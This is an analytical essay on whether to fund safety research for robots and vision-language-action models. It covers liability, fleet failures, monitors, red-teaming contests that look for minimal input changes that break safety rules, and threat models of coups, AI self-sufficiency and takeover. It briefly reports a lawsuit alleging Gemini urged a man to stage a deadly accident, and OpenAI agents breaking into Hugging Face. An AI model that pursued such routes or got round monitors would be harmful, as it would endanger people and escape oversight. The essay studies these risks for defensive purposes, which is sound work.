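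Researchers can stage only the failures they think of, such as a weak grip or an early release. Failures that nobody anticipated are more likely to appear in deployed fleets. If a household robot has one near miss every 10,000 hours, a fleet of 10,000 robots that each work eight hours a day would have eight near misses a day. A laboratory that runs one robot for 2,000 hours a year would have one every five years.

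The companies that run the fleets have understandable reasons to keep these recordings private. The recordings may show the inside of customers' homes, serve as evidence in a lawsuit, or help a competitor train its own robots. Removing faces and voices would not fully protect privacy, because a floor plan can also identify a home.

### What money can and cannot buy

Funding can readily pay for robot arms, computing and operators, and a shared laboratory could spread the cost. With ten robots, the 250-hour test would take less than a week. Funding can also pay for better simulators, though nobody knows how much money it would take to make their safety results reliable.

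However, a laboratory with ten robots, each running for 2,000 hours a year, would need 1,500 years to reach the 30 million injury-free hours that rule out a rate above one serious injury per 10 million hours. Only a large fleet can accumulate that many hours, and by then the robots are already working near people. Researchers can offer to pay for a company's failure records or access to a closed model, but the company can refuse.

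Money also cannot make it acceptable to put people in serious danger for an experiment. Adults can consent to light contact with a padded arm, and researchers can use an instrumented dummy to measure blows too hard for volunteers. But a toddler cannot consent, and a dummy does not run up and reach for a mug as a toddler might. Researchers could film children from behind a screen, or fill the mug with cool water and tell the robot that it is hot tea. The second test could measure whether the robot moves the mug away in time, but not whether it would recognise hot tea by itself.

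## Reasons for the low attention and whether they hold

The difficulty of running real trials, including a lack of equipment, helps explain why few safety researchers work on robots, but it doesn't show that their time is better spent on other problems. A field can overlook a problem by accident and still be right to leave it alone, so the causes of neglect and the justifications for it need separate evidence.

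### Possible causes

There is little evidence on why attention is low. Most of the explanations come from people who are founding organisations to change this, and are based on their impressions rather than on surveys of researchers' reasons.

The founders of the Physical AI Safety Institute attribute the low attention to habit, writing that most safety work assumes risky AI will resemble today's language models and do harm by hacking or by giving people instructions. They also blame the lack of a course or textbook, which leaves newcomers to piece the subject together from industrial safety, language-model safety and robotics research. The cost of hardware probably discourages some people too, but it can't be the whole explanation. Anyone with a computer can test a language model's plans for a simulated robot, yet there is no mention of a robot in Arb's list of more than 500 alignment titles.

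A lack of funding may have contributed to the low attention, but that may be changing. Coefficient Giving's *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* lists robotics among the "blind spots" of AI safety and invites funding applications for work on it. The funder doesn't claim to know how the gap arose, and it lists as an open question why the leading AI companies were slow to take up robotics, although OpenAI at least has given reasons for closing its early team. The same note cites the research group Epoch AI's finding that the largest models for robotic manipulation are trained with roughly 1% of the computing power used for frontier models in other areas. People who judge which models matter by computing power would easily overlook them.

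Some researchers may also have considered robots and set them aside. In *Jan Erik Vinje's Shortform*, Vinje complains that the field cares too little about robots, even though they are central to well-known accounts of AI catastrophe such as the *AI 2027* scenario. But Vinje grants that a sufficiently advanced AI might soon "solve robotics" by itself. Researchers who expect this have a reason to work on advanced AI first.

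### The case for more attention

The Physical AI Safety Institute's founders call robot safety important, neglected and tractable. For that to justify moving people and money into the field, five premises have to hold:

1. The harm could be severe.
2. It could come soon.
3. Robot makers, buyers, courts and regulators will not prevent it by themselves.
4. Safety work on language models will not cover it.
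5. Outside researchers can help without speeding up dangerous capabilities.

The premise about timing has reasonable support, since the middle deployment forecast leaves almost no spare time, though such forecasts have been poor at predicting useful work. The premise about language models is partly true, because many methods carry over only if someone applies them again to robots. The premises about severity, incentives and side effects are harder to judge. Funding a few research grants requires much less evidence than moving a tenth of all alignment researchers to robots.

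### Routes to catastrophe

Today, an AI system pursuing a harmful goal in the physical world usually needs a person's help. The Institute's founders illustrate this with a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini sent a man to a storage unit at Miami International Airport to stage a "catastrophic accident" involving a truck. No truck came, and he gave up and went home. The founders argue that a robot would not have needed a human's help. But on this account the man was willing to go, and the lack of a truck would have stopped a robot too. The case is better evidence that people are already an unreliable safeguard. The founders add that they know of no current model that pursues such goals without a long conversation first, though household robots will have long conversations too.

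Alt's *Threat Models & Mitigations from Physical AGI* lists five threats from advanced robots: violence by autonomous machines, help with bioweapons, capture of infrastructure by self-replicating machines, coups, and emotional manipulation.

The argument about coups is the simplest. Alt and colleagues point out that a coup needs soldiers who will go along with it, and that automating an army could cut the number of people who must agree from thousands to a few. If each of *n* people refuses an unlawful order with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance that all of them obey is

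(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

If each person independently has only a 1% chance of refusing, the chance that everyone obeys is about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 soldiers and 95% for five commanders. This calculation only illustrates why the number of people matters, because real coups don't need everyone to obey and soldiers watch what their comrades do.

Because the robots in this scenario do exactly what their commanders want, research that made robots follow instructions more reliably would make the danger worse. Protection would have to come from robots that refuse unlawful orders or from laws on who may command them, and it would concern military drones much more than household robots. Coefficient Giving notes that systems far short of a robot army might also be catastrophic if they could attack world leaders or run a biological laboratory by themselves. OpenAI's biology threshold already covers much of the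 laboratory case.

Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. He starts from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it holds. He then calculates the fastest the whole system could grow if it put its output into more machines, including robots. He finds that physical output would double about once a year, or in less than two years allowing for construction delays.

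The calculation assumes that AI can already do human work at a competitive cost, so it is no evidence that this will happen. Binder also estimates how quickly a $30,000 robot would pay for itself if it worked around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour:

$30,000 ÷ ($30 × 24 × 7) ≈ 6 weeks.

If the robot worked at half a person's speed and was out of service half the time, it would still earn back its cost in only about 24 weeks, excluding repairs. The conclusion holds even if the robot performs fairly poorly, but not if it wears out in its first month.

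An automated industry would not be a catastrophe in itself, but it would be dangerous because whoever controlled it would no longer need anyone else's cooperation. Binder argues that governments have had to answer to citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. He also points out that if two rival economies both doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would have four times its rival's output.

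The third route is an AI system that no longer needs people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could keep itself running and growing if every human died. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

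Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI system might need to coerce or win over only a small group. Lee doubts that the number could fall so far, because a mine in Chile where machines do 99% of the work still needs someone there to do the rest.

Some versions of this story do not require robots. In January 2026, Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI systems would destroy themselves if they killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient. But she thought they might take control of the world while still relying on people for physical work, and that tiny machines inspired by biology could make AI self-sufficient before robots do. *The industrial explosion*, the forum version of Davidson and Hadshar's argument, estimates that human workers directed by AI could raise physical output tenfold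 within a few years, before robots replaced them.

Most robot failures are local, with one machine hurting one person before someone switches it off. Shared software makes larger accidents possible, such as the hypothetical update that killed 1,000 people, but even that would fall far short of ending human control. A digital AI capable of the larger schemes would probably have faster options that require few or no robots, such as cyberattacks or helping someone make a pathogen.

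The severity premise is therefore well supported for accidents across a fleet. The routes to catastrophe are coherent, but they depend on much more capable systems. Preventing them also takes different work, since training a VLA not to spill boiling water would do little to prevent a coup.

### Liability, recalls and cautious buyers

Robot makers have good reasons to prevent failures that their customers can see. The Institute's founders write that robot models typically succeed 80–90% of the time in controlled tests, and they expect consumers to reject a robot that fails that often. The founders leave these failures to the makers, who must fix them to sell their robots.

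Lawsuits and recalls extend this pressure to rarer injuries, but only as far as injured people can win. Suppose that a fault injures one person a year and causes $10 million of harm. If victims win half their cases, because they often can't prove whether the model, the hardware or a recent update was to blame, the maker expects to pay

0.5 × $10 million = $5 million a year.

Fixing the fault for $8 million a year would be worthwhile for society, but the maker would lose money. The founders call the liability rules for such products unclear, and software that can change at any time makes it harder to establish what went wrong.

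Liability deters companies least from the largest accidents. At $10 million a death, an update that killed 1,000 people would cost $10 billion, more than five times what Figure has raised. A company can't pay more than it has, so beyond that point a worse accident costs its owners no more. Compulsory insurance could cover some of the damages a company couldn't pay, though insurers would struggle to set a price without data on injury rates.

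Buyers' caution mainly protects buyers. An employer may accept a risk to its staff, and a visiting child has no say in what the household bought. Alt and colleagues give the example of British factories in the 1830s, where many workers lost hands or fingers to machines before regulation addressed the danger. The people who bought the goods did not face that danger. Alt and colleagues also expect international competition to push companies and governments to deploy robots before they are safe.

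Machines already on the streets have a mixed record. The Institute's founders cite delivery robots that shattered two Chicago bus shelters within seven days. Avoiding a bus shelter is a much clearer goal than behaving safely in a kitchen. Driverless cars are more encouraging. Waymo has a strong record, and Cruise lost its permits and then its funding after one badly handled crash. But regulators could see driverless car crashes and withdraw permits. American makers of household robots face no comparable permit system, and the public may never learn of the defects they report.

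These pressures all depend on someone tracing a harm to a robot. The founders worry most about models that do well in tests and then cause unexpected harm in use. A maker can't fix a fault it doesn't know about, and the threat of a lawsuit may discourage it from looking, because its records could be used as evidence against it. In a coup, the customer would want the dangerous behaviour, so buyers' caution and product recalls would not help.

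Market pressure and existing law can therefore deal with frequent, visible failures. They are much less dependable for rare faults, for harm to people who did not choose the robot, and for accidents that cause more damage than a company can pay for. Better reporting rules would improve incentives without new research on models, so this premise supports policy work at least as much as laboratory work.

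### When safety research makes robots more capable

Outside researchers can contribute something. Peng and colleagues reduced safety violations by retraining an open model, and Buurmeijer and colleagues steered one while it ran. But similar work can also make robots more useful. If a test reveals why a robot drops mugs, its maker can use the result to fix the problem, and a method for slowing an arm near people could also be used to speed it up when nobody is there. ShieldVLA's safety training came with a higher task success rate than the method it was meant to improve on. Safety measures can also make models less useful. In *IS-Bench*, models completed fewer tasks when they listed risks first.

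Alt and colleagues accept that evaluation, monitoring, interpretability and alignment methods can all speed up capabilities, but argue that a well-planned research agenda and selective publication can advance safety faster than other technologies. They don't demonstrate this, and selective publication prevents other researchers from checking or building on the withheld results.

A larger side effect may come through sales. If a safeguard halves the injury rate per robot but makes robots acceptable to three times as many customers, injuries change by a factor of

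3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

Safer robots would attract more customers, but this is no reason to keep robots dangerous, since those customers also get the benefits. The growth in demand matters more to anyone worried about a self-sustaining robot industry, because every gain in reliability brings that industry closer. Better steering would also help whoever controls the robots, including someone who wanted to use them in a coup.

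Most safety research probably has little effect on robots' capabilities. Companies have raised $18.7 billion to improve robots and would find most of the same improvements themselves. A few dozen safety researchers would add little to that effort but a lot to a field with so few people. The effect could be larger if safety researchers discovered something important that the companies had missed, such as a much cheaper way to teach robots to handle objects. Collecting injury records or measuring how hard a robot hits a dummy is unlikely to lead to such a discovery.

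### If digital AI comes first

The most serious objection to robot safety research is that robots could be dangerous but people should not work on the problem now. Few critics have set out this objection at length, and it appears mainly in the writing of people who reject it. The white paper has drawn little public criticism.

The full objection is that AI that can do research will probably arrive before dexterous robots are common. AI companies are already automating their own work, and Binder writes that researchers at the frontier companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Robots, meanwhile, still lack good hands, and factories take years to build. Thousands of copies of the research AI could then work on robot safety, improve the simulators and design the tests, and finish in months what a small field would take a decade to do. If that AI is safe, today's robot research will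 soon be obsolete. If it is unsafe, a well-behaved household robot will not protect anyone from it. The objection concludes that, in both cases, researchers should spend their time now on making digital AI safe.

Binder's view of robots strengthens the objection. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. Robots would then run on the general-purpose AI that alignment researchers already study, and methods designed for today's VLAs might become obsolete. GPT-6 Astra's success with simulated robot arms offers some support for this, but its commands damaged real equipment, so its general ability did not make its movements safe.

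The Institute's founders reply that robot models with robust manual skills could arrive before digital AI can advance robotics research by itself, because companies are investing billions and each deployed robot can supply more training data. They also suggest, more speculatively, that general intelligence may emerge from systems that learn by acting in the world. If so, safety researchers who concentrate on language models are studying the wrong kind of system.

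Their reply shows that the order is uncertain, which may be enough. Let *p* be the chance that AI able to do research arrives before robots are widespread, and *q* the chance that it then makes robots safe in time. Even if early robot research turns out to be worthless whenever both things happen, it keeps a share of its value equal to

1 − *pq*.

Someone who put *p* at 80% and *q* at 75% would still expect it to keep 40%.

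There are several reasons to doubt that *q* is high. Automated researchers could think faster, but they would still need real trials, at least until simulators could predict safety violations. They might also have little time. Binder expects robot production to grow from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years of the arrival of human-level AI. AI companies say they will redirect AI labour to alignment and security during such a period, but none had committed to a specific share, according to podcast host Rob Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Cotra recorded in October 2025. Robot safety would have to compete for whatever labour they provided. Alt and colleagues expect robots to acquire many separate skills during a transition in which people are already using them, and reject the idea that anyone will "solve" robotics in one step.

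Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities and the first 100 million or more affordable, repairable ones. He points to Starship's delivery robots, which seemed to work well six years ago and are still not everywhere. If hardware spreads that slowly, automated researchers would have years to work on safety before most of the robots existed.

Several developments would help to decide the matter:

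| Evidence | Effect on the objection |
|---|---|
| AI systems lead robotics research while robots still fail at unfamiliar chores | Stronger |
| Robots do unfamiliar chores reliably while people still lead robotics research | Weaker |
| An AI system designs a safeguard that also works on real robots | Stronger |
| AI companies reserve a stated share of AI labour for safety, including robots | Stronger |
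| Makers produce cheap humanoids that run for years with few repairs | Weaker, because less time remains |
| Practice at physical tasks makes models much better at other work | Weaker, because advanced AI may then come from robot models |

Some of this can be measured within two or three years. Lee would watch the number, abilities, cost and repairability of humanoids. Cotra wants a graph of improvements in robotic hands and a map of the AI supply chain that shows which steps still need people. Alt and colleagues say they would accept that robot models need no special safety methods if there were strong evidence that having a body does not help models learn, though they would still want ways to monitor robots and specify safe behaviour.

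Until such evidence arrives, the objection is a good reason for most alignment researchers to stay with digital AI, but it doesn't justify having almost none of them work on robots. Automated researchers could also start sooner if people had already collected injury data and worked out which tests on real robots can be trusted.

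## Research proposals and which are worth funding

Two years before RT-2, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) called for formal safety tests and realistic simulators for robot foundation models, and urged researchers to tackle these problems before building the models. Companies built the models without waiting for that work. Funders who want to support it now can choose from several research agendas, but most of them were written by people who would receive some of the money.

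### Training new researchers

The Physical AI Safety Institute proposes to run a fellowship rather than become a laboratory. Its founders reason that five in-house researchers would probably have done good work elsewhere anyway, whereas a fellowship could train thirty people a year and place them in companies and universities. Fellows in each 12-week cohort would get a mentor, a stipend, computing resources and access to robots. The suggested subjects are the internals of robot models, attacks on those models, monitors that detect unfamiliar situations, whether safe behaviour learned in simulation carries over to physical robots, and the security of deployed fleets.

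The institute also plans two workshops a year alongside robotics conferences. Some would draft a shared research agenda, and others would run contests. In one proposed contest, entrants would look for the smallest change to an image or instruction that makes a simulated VLA break a safety rule. The institute would pay for entrants' computing and run the finalists' work on real robots. A free online course would follow in 2027, so it can draw on what the first fellows and contests find.

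The founders want to be judged mainly by how many people work on robot safety who otherwise would not have. A funder could estimate this by asking the institute to track the applicants it narrowly rejected, since nobody can observe what the fellows would have done without the fellowship. If 20 of 30 fellows were still in the field two years later, compared with 8 of 30 narrowly rejected applicants, the fellowship would probably have added about 12 researchers.

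The founders research interpretability, which they list first among the fellowship subjects. They know it well, but outside advisers should help choose which subjects get fellowship places.

### Testing robots in the laboratory

Convergent Robotics would do its own research. Alt and colleagues plan to "red-team" leading robot models by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour before someone else does, in physical scenarios based on specific threats. They would take the results directly to model developers and robot makers, and work with standards bodies. They are looking for partners in biosecurity, cybersecurity and manufacturing. One of their first research questions is how to build a realistic test environment, so the first year will probably produce more methods than findings.

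Alt has argued that a lack of empirical evidence holds back work on the threats from advanced robots. He is probably right, but his own organisation would supply that evidence. Working directly with companies creates another difficulty, because a company can exclude testers who embarrass it. A grant could require Convergent to publish serious findings after a fixed delay, such as 90 days, whether or not the company agrees.

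The choice of scenarios matters as much as the hardware. Lindahl (2025) describes a study in which every model tested failed. The study, co-written by a researcher then at Carnegie Mellon University, drew its harmful tasks from research and FBI reports on technology-based abuse, such as stalking with hidden trackers and spy cameras. Red-teamers who think mainly about bioweapons could easily overlook an abusive partner who gives orders to a household robot.

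### Robotics academics and their funders

Robey and colleagues propose three lines of defence: explicit written rules for the model, safety checks at several stages of the robot's software, and training data that includes safety information. According to GRASP Lab, their funders included the US National Science Foundation, Coefficient Giving and DARPA, the US military's research agency, through a programme called SAFRON. The subject therefore already receives some public and philanthropic money, but dedicated funding is tiny compared with what companies have raised to build the robots. The World Economic Forum's *AI is interacting with the real world* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the balance between building these systems and securing them.

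### Policy proposals

Perlo and colleagues recommend more safety research, but most of their proposals are for governments and standards bodies:

- *Certification:* a robot would have to pass safety evaluations before public use. Its maker would publish a "model card" describing how it trained the system, how the system scored on safety tests and where it is meant to work. Governments could then make it illegal to use the robot anywhere else.
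- *Recorders:* industry standards would require a "black box" that keeps the robot's sensor data, and if possible its reasoning, from the minutes before an accident.
- *Liability:* the law would name who answers for an autonomous robot, as British law does for self-driving cars, and settle who is responsible when a new model runs on old hardware.
- *Economic and social planning:* governments would draft support for displaced workers, and consider whether to keep robots out of some settings altogether.

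Certification would vary with the risk, so a toy would face different tests from a driverless limousine. Perlo and colleagues cite a RAND paper on robots and frontier AI for this idea. They also mention a stricter option that would allow companies to sell only systems with quantitative proof of safety.

The main weakness of mandatory certification is that few suitable tests exist. Perlo and colleagues concede that consumer laboratories, which now test materials and locks, can't realistically evaluate these systems. A certificate introduced too early would probably cover wiring and force limits, and buyers might assume it covered the model's decisions too. Recorders can be introduced sooner, though details such as how long to keep the records still need to be settled. Perlo and colleagues note that one EU law requires makers to keep safety records for a year, while another requires at least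 six months.

Certification would mostly create work for regulators and testing bodies, whereas several of the people who wrote the proposals could apply for the research money. The agendas are also less independent than their number suggests. Three people worked on both the policy proposals and the academics' three lines of defence. Coefficient Giving helped fund the academics and, under its former name, the RAND programme, though RAND says donors don't influence its findings.

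### Questions that remain open

Alt and colleagues call the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning researchers have not yet agreed on which questions to ask. The main gaps fall under five headings.

In alignment, nobody knows how to specify safe behaviour when the same movement can be right or wrong. A robot that grips a child's arm hard may be hurting the child or pulling it out of the road. The difference depends on the purpose of the grip and what would have happened without it, and no sensor records either. Control is difficult because a person often can't step in quickly enough and stopping isn't always safe. Engineers would need a check that the model can't bypass and that can catch dangers the model misses.

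For evaluation, the existing reliability standards were written for predictable machines, and engineers have no accepted way to certify a neural network that controls movement. Robots can also affect each other without communicating, which wouldn't appear in message logs. If one robot leaves a box in an aisle, for example, another may change course towards a group of people. In governance, courts will have to divide responsibility among the model's developer, the company that installed the robot and whoever operated it. Insurers may settle much of this before the courts do, by refusing to cover robots whose risks they can't price.

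### Five criteria for choosing

A funder can't answer all of these questions, and some answers would be worth much more than others. Five criteria are useful for comparing projects:

- the size of the harm that the project addresses
- whether a robot maker would do the work anyway
- whether the results would survive a change in how developers design models
- the cost
- the risk of making robots more capable without making them safer.

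The first four can go into a rough formula. Let *H* be the harm that success would prevent, *p* the chance of success, *a* the chance that a maker would do the work anyway, *s* the chance that the results outlast the current design, and *C* the cost. The value per dollar is then

*H* × *p* × (1 − *a*) × *s* ÷ *C*.

Suppose two projects are equal in harm, chance of success and cost. If one has *a* = 0.7 and *s* = 0.4, its remaining factors multiply to 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If the other has *a* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.9, they multiply to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the second project is worth six times as much. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but multiplying them shows how one very low factor can make a project a poor choice even if it looks good in every other respect. The risk of aiding capabilities works better as a separate check, because a large enough risk should rule a project out.

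### Eight candidates

The judgements and costs below are rough estimates.

| Candidate | Harm addressed | Would a maker do it anyway? | Survives a new model design? | First-year cost | Help to capabilities | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking simulated safety results on real robots | Any harm that people judge by simulation | Partly, but it may not publish bad results | Mostly | $0.3 million | Some, through better simulators | Fund now |
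| Public incident database | Injuries of every kind, including rare ones as fleets grow | Unlikely | Yes | $0.5 million | Very little | Fund now |
| Failures shared across a fleet | The largest accidents | Partly | Yes | $0.5 million | Little | Fund now |
| Safeguards independent of the model | Harmful orders and dangerous movements | Partly | Yes, if truly independent | $0.5 million | Some, by making robots easier to sell | Fund now |
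| Safety cases for home robots | Injuries at home | Only if buyers or regulators ask | The structure does, but much of the evidence doesn't | $0.2 million | Very little | One trial case |
| Interpretability of VLAs | Possibly hidden goals | Unlikely | Doubtful | $0.2 million | Some | Small grants |
| Shared hardware for outside testers | Depends on the tests | Unlikely | Yes | $3.5 million | Little | Wait for better tests |
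| Detection of unfamiliar situations | Accidents in unusual conditions | Largely | Uncertain | $0.3 million | Considerable | Only independent tests |

Detecting unfamiliar situations ranks low because makers need it to sell a working robot and researchers already study it. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) cites several such projects, including SAFE, which detects failures across many tasks, and Ask Before You Act, which uses a VLA's uncertainty to decide when someone should intervene. An independent test of these monitors would still be useful. The Physical AI Safety Institute proposes to score them partly by AUROC, the chance that a monitor rates a random unfamiliar episode as stranger than a random familiar one. A monitor that caught 95% of unfamiliar situations and raised a false alarm in 5% of familiar ones would have an AUROC of at least about 0.95. But if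 one task in 1,000 were unfamiliar, it would raise 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones in 100,000 tasks. Most owners would switch off such a monitor, so the test should also report how many false alarms a household would get in a week.

Independent safeguards are a better choice because they can stay in use after the model is replaced. As Kim and colleagues argue, safety training inside a model leaves nothing to stop an unsafe movement when that training fails. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) introduces RoboGuard, which works out safety rules for the robot's current surroundings and then produces a plan that follows them. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) instead adds a final layer that keeps movements within set limits, and reports that it worked with several model designs with little loss of performance. An expert still has to write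 the limits for each task and robot, and the paper does not settle how to define safety more generally. A grant should pay for work on that problem, since another demonstration with hand-written limits would add little.

Shared failures could cause the largest accidents, yet little published research deals with them. A useful study would work out how many robots should receive an update before the rest. If a fault would injure someone at 1% of robots within a week, a one-week trial on 100 robots would have a 63% chance of revealing it, and a trial on 300 would have a 95% chance. If near misses were ten times as common as injuries and the robots recorded them, about 30 robots would be enough for a 95% chance. Researchers could also test whether models from different developers fail in the same scenes. If they do, a second model would be a poor check on the first.

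Interpretability might eventually reveal a goal that nobody gave the robot, which few other methods could do. But the Physical AI Safety Institute itself warns that many techniques for language models may not work on the separate modules that generate movement in newer VLAs, and that public robot data may be too narrow for some techniques. Small grants are enough to test whether these techniques work on robots.

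Shared hardware costs the most and depends on the other projects. Without trustworthy tests, outside researchers would mostly produce demonstrations.

| Candidate | Who works on it | Sign of success | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking simulated safety results | The *ManiGuard* researchers; a proposed fellowship subject | Simulated violation rates predict real ones in new scenes | They don't, even after engineers correct the simulator |
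| Public incident database | Vehicle regulators have a model; Perlo and colleagues propose recorders | A report from one maker leads another to fix the same fault | After two years, most entries come from news stories |
| Shared failures | Few people; fleet security is a proposed fellowship subject | Small trial groups reveal deliberately planted faults | Planted faults reach most of the fleet |
| Independent safeguards | Kim and colleagues; Robey and colleagues; the RoboGuard researchers | One safeguard cuts violations on three different models and blocks few safe tasks | Engineers must rewrite it for every task, or attackers get round it |
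| Safety cases for home robots | Mostly vehicle engineers so far | Hostile reviewers find no serious hazard that the case missed | Only a robot too restricted to sell can pass |
| Interpretability of VLAs | Häon, Buurmeijer, Swann and their colleagues | Internal signals predict unsafe movements earlier than cameras do | The methods work only for height and speed |
| Shared hardware | Convergent Robotics; the Physical AI Safety Institute, for contest finalists | Outsiders find a serious fault and the maker fixes it | The robots stand idle, or makers withhold their models |
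| Detection of unfamiliar situations | The SAFE and Ask Before You Act researchers, among others | Monitors catch hazards that nobody planted, with few false alarms | Users switch the monitors off |

### A sample grant

Suppose a university group applies for money to check simulated safety results on real robots. *ManiGuard* found almost no match between simulated and real results, but its samples were so small that noise could have hidden one.

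The group would build 20 tabletop scenes, each with a hazard, such as a full mug beside a laptop or a knife beside a dummy hand fitted with force sensors. It would run two open models in every scene: OpenVLA, which produces action tokens, and π0.5, which has a separate module for movement. Each of the 40 combinations of scene and model would get 150 real trials, for a total of 6,000, or 500 robot-hours at five minutes per trial. No person would need to be within reach of the arms. The group would publish the simulator's predicted violation rates before starting the real trials, so nobody could adjust them afterwards.

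If the real violation rate in a condition is 20%, 150 trials will usually measure it to within about 6 percentage points, compared with 14 points in *ManiGuard*. If the true rates vary between conditions with a standard deviation of 10 points, a perfect simulator's predictions would have a correlation of about 0.95 with the measured rates, so noise could no longer explain a correlation near zero.

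All the costs below are assumptions except the price of the arms.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Four OpenArms, for two test stations | $14,000 |
| Cameras, force sensors, dummy hands and spare parts | $26,000 |
| Computing | $30,000 |
| Laboratory space | $10,000 |
| Researchers | $170,000 |
| Robot operators | $30,000 |
| Repeat of some trials by a second laboratory | $20,000 |
| Total | $300,000 |

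The experiment would succeed if the simulated and real violation rates had a correlation of at least 0.7 and differed by no more than 5 percentage points on average. The second requirement matters because the correlation would still be perfect if the simulator halved every rate. With 40 conditions, if the measured correlation were 0.7, the true correlation would plausibly be between 0.50 and 0.83. That range should be somewhat wider because each scene appears twice.

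The grant would have two stopping points. In the fourth month, the group would repeat ten conditions on another day. If the new rates differed from the old ones by more than chance would explain, the funder would pause the project until the group could measure violations reliably. After the main trials, the group could correct the simulator once, using direct measurements of friction and stiffness. If the correlation was still below 0.3, the funder would refuse a second year and the group would publish the result. Regulators and buyers would then have good reason to reject simulated violation rates as evidence of safety.

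Even if this research succeeded completely, it would leave a large gap. A simulator that predicts violations occurring in 20% of trials, which are easy to study, may still miss one that occurs once in 10,000 trials.

### The case for funding none of it

A funder could reasonably reject all eight candidates and spend the money on language-model safety. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a robot, and a more capable system that escaped human control could do far more damage than a faulty household machine. Research on language models is also much faster and cheaper, and some of it would help make robots safer, since a language model often plans their actions. If general-purpose models later replace today's VLAs, much of the work on VLAs will have been wasted. The thirty fellows a year would also include people who could have worked on language models instead.

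Diminishing returns are the main reply. If each doubling of a field's budget brings about the same amount of progress, the value of the next dollar is proportional to

importance of the problem ÷ current spending.

Suppose, using invented figures, that language-model safety receives $500 million a year and robot safety $10 million. Robot safety would deserve the next dollar if it were at least 2% as important. People who care almost entirely about human extinction may put its importance below 2%. People who also count ordinary injuries, or who expect robots to make coups easier, may put it well above. The formula overstates the case for funding small fields, because early money can achieve little if few people know how to use it.

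The choice also depends on the funder. A robotics programme at the National Science Foundation or DARPA may be unable to fund chatbot research, so money it doesn't spend on robot safety would probably go to more research on what robots can do. The objection is therefore weak for these funders.

The objection has more force for a philanthropic funder who can support either field, especially against the fellowship and the shared hardware, which would take the most people and money. It is weakest against the incident database, which needs safety engineers and injury researchers more than specialists in language models. A funder who accepts most of the objection could still pay for the database and the sample grant, which together would cost $800,000 in the first year, and wait for the results before deciding on the rest.
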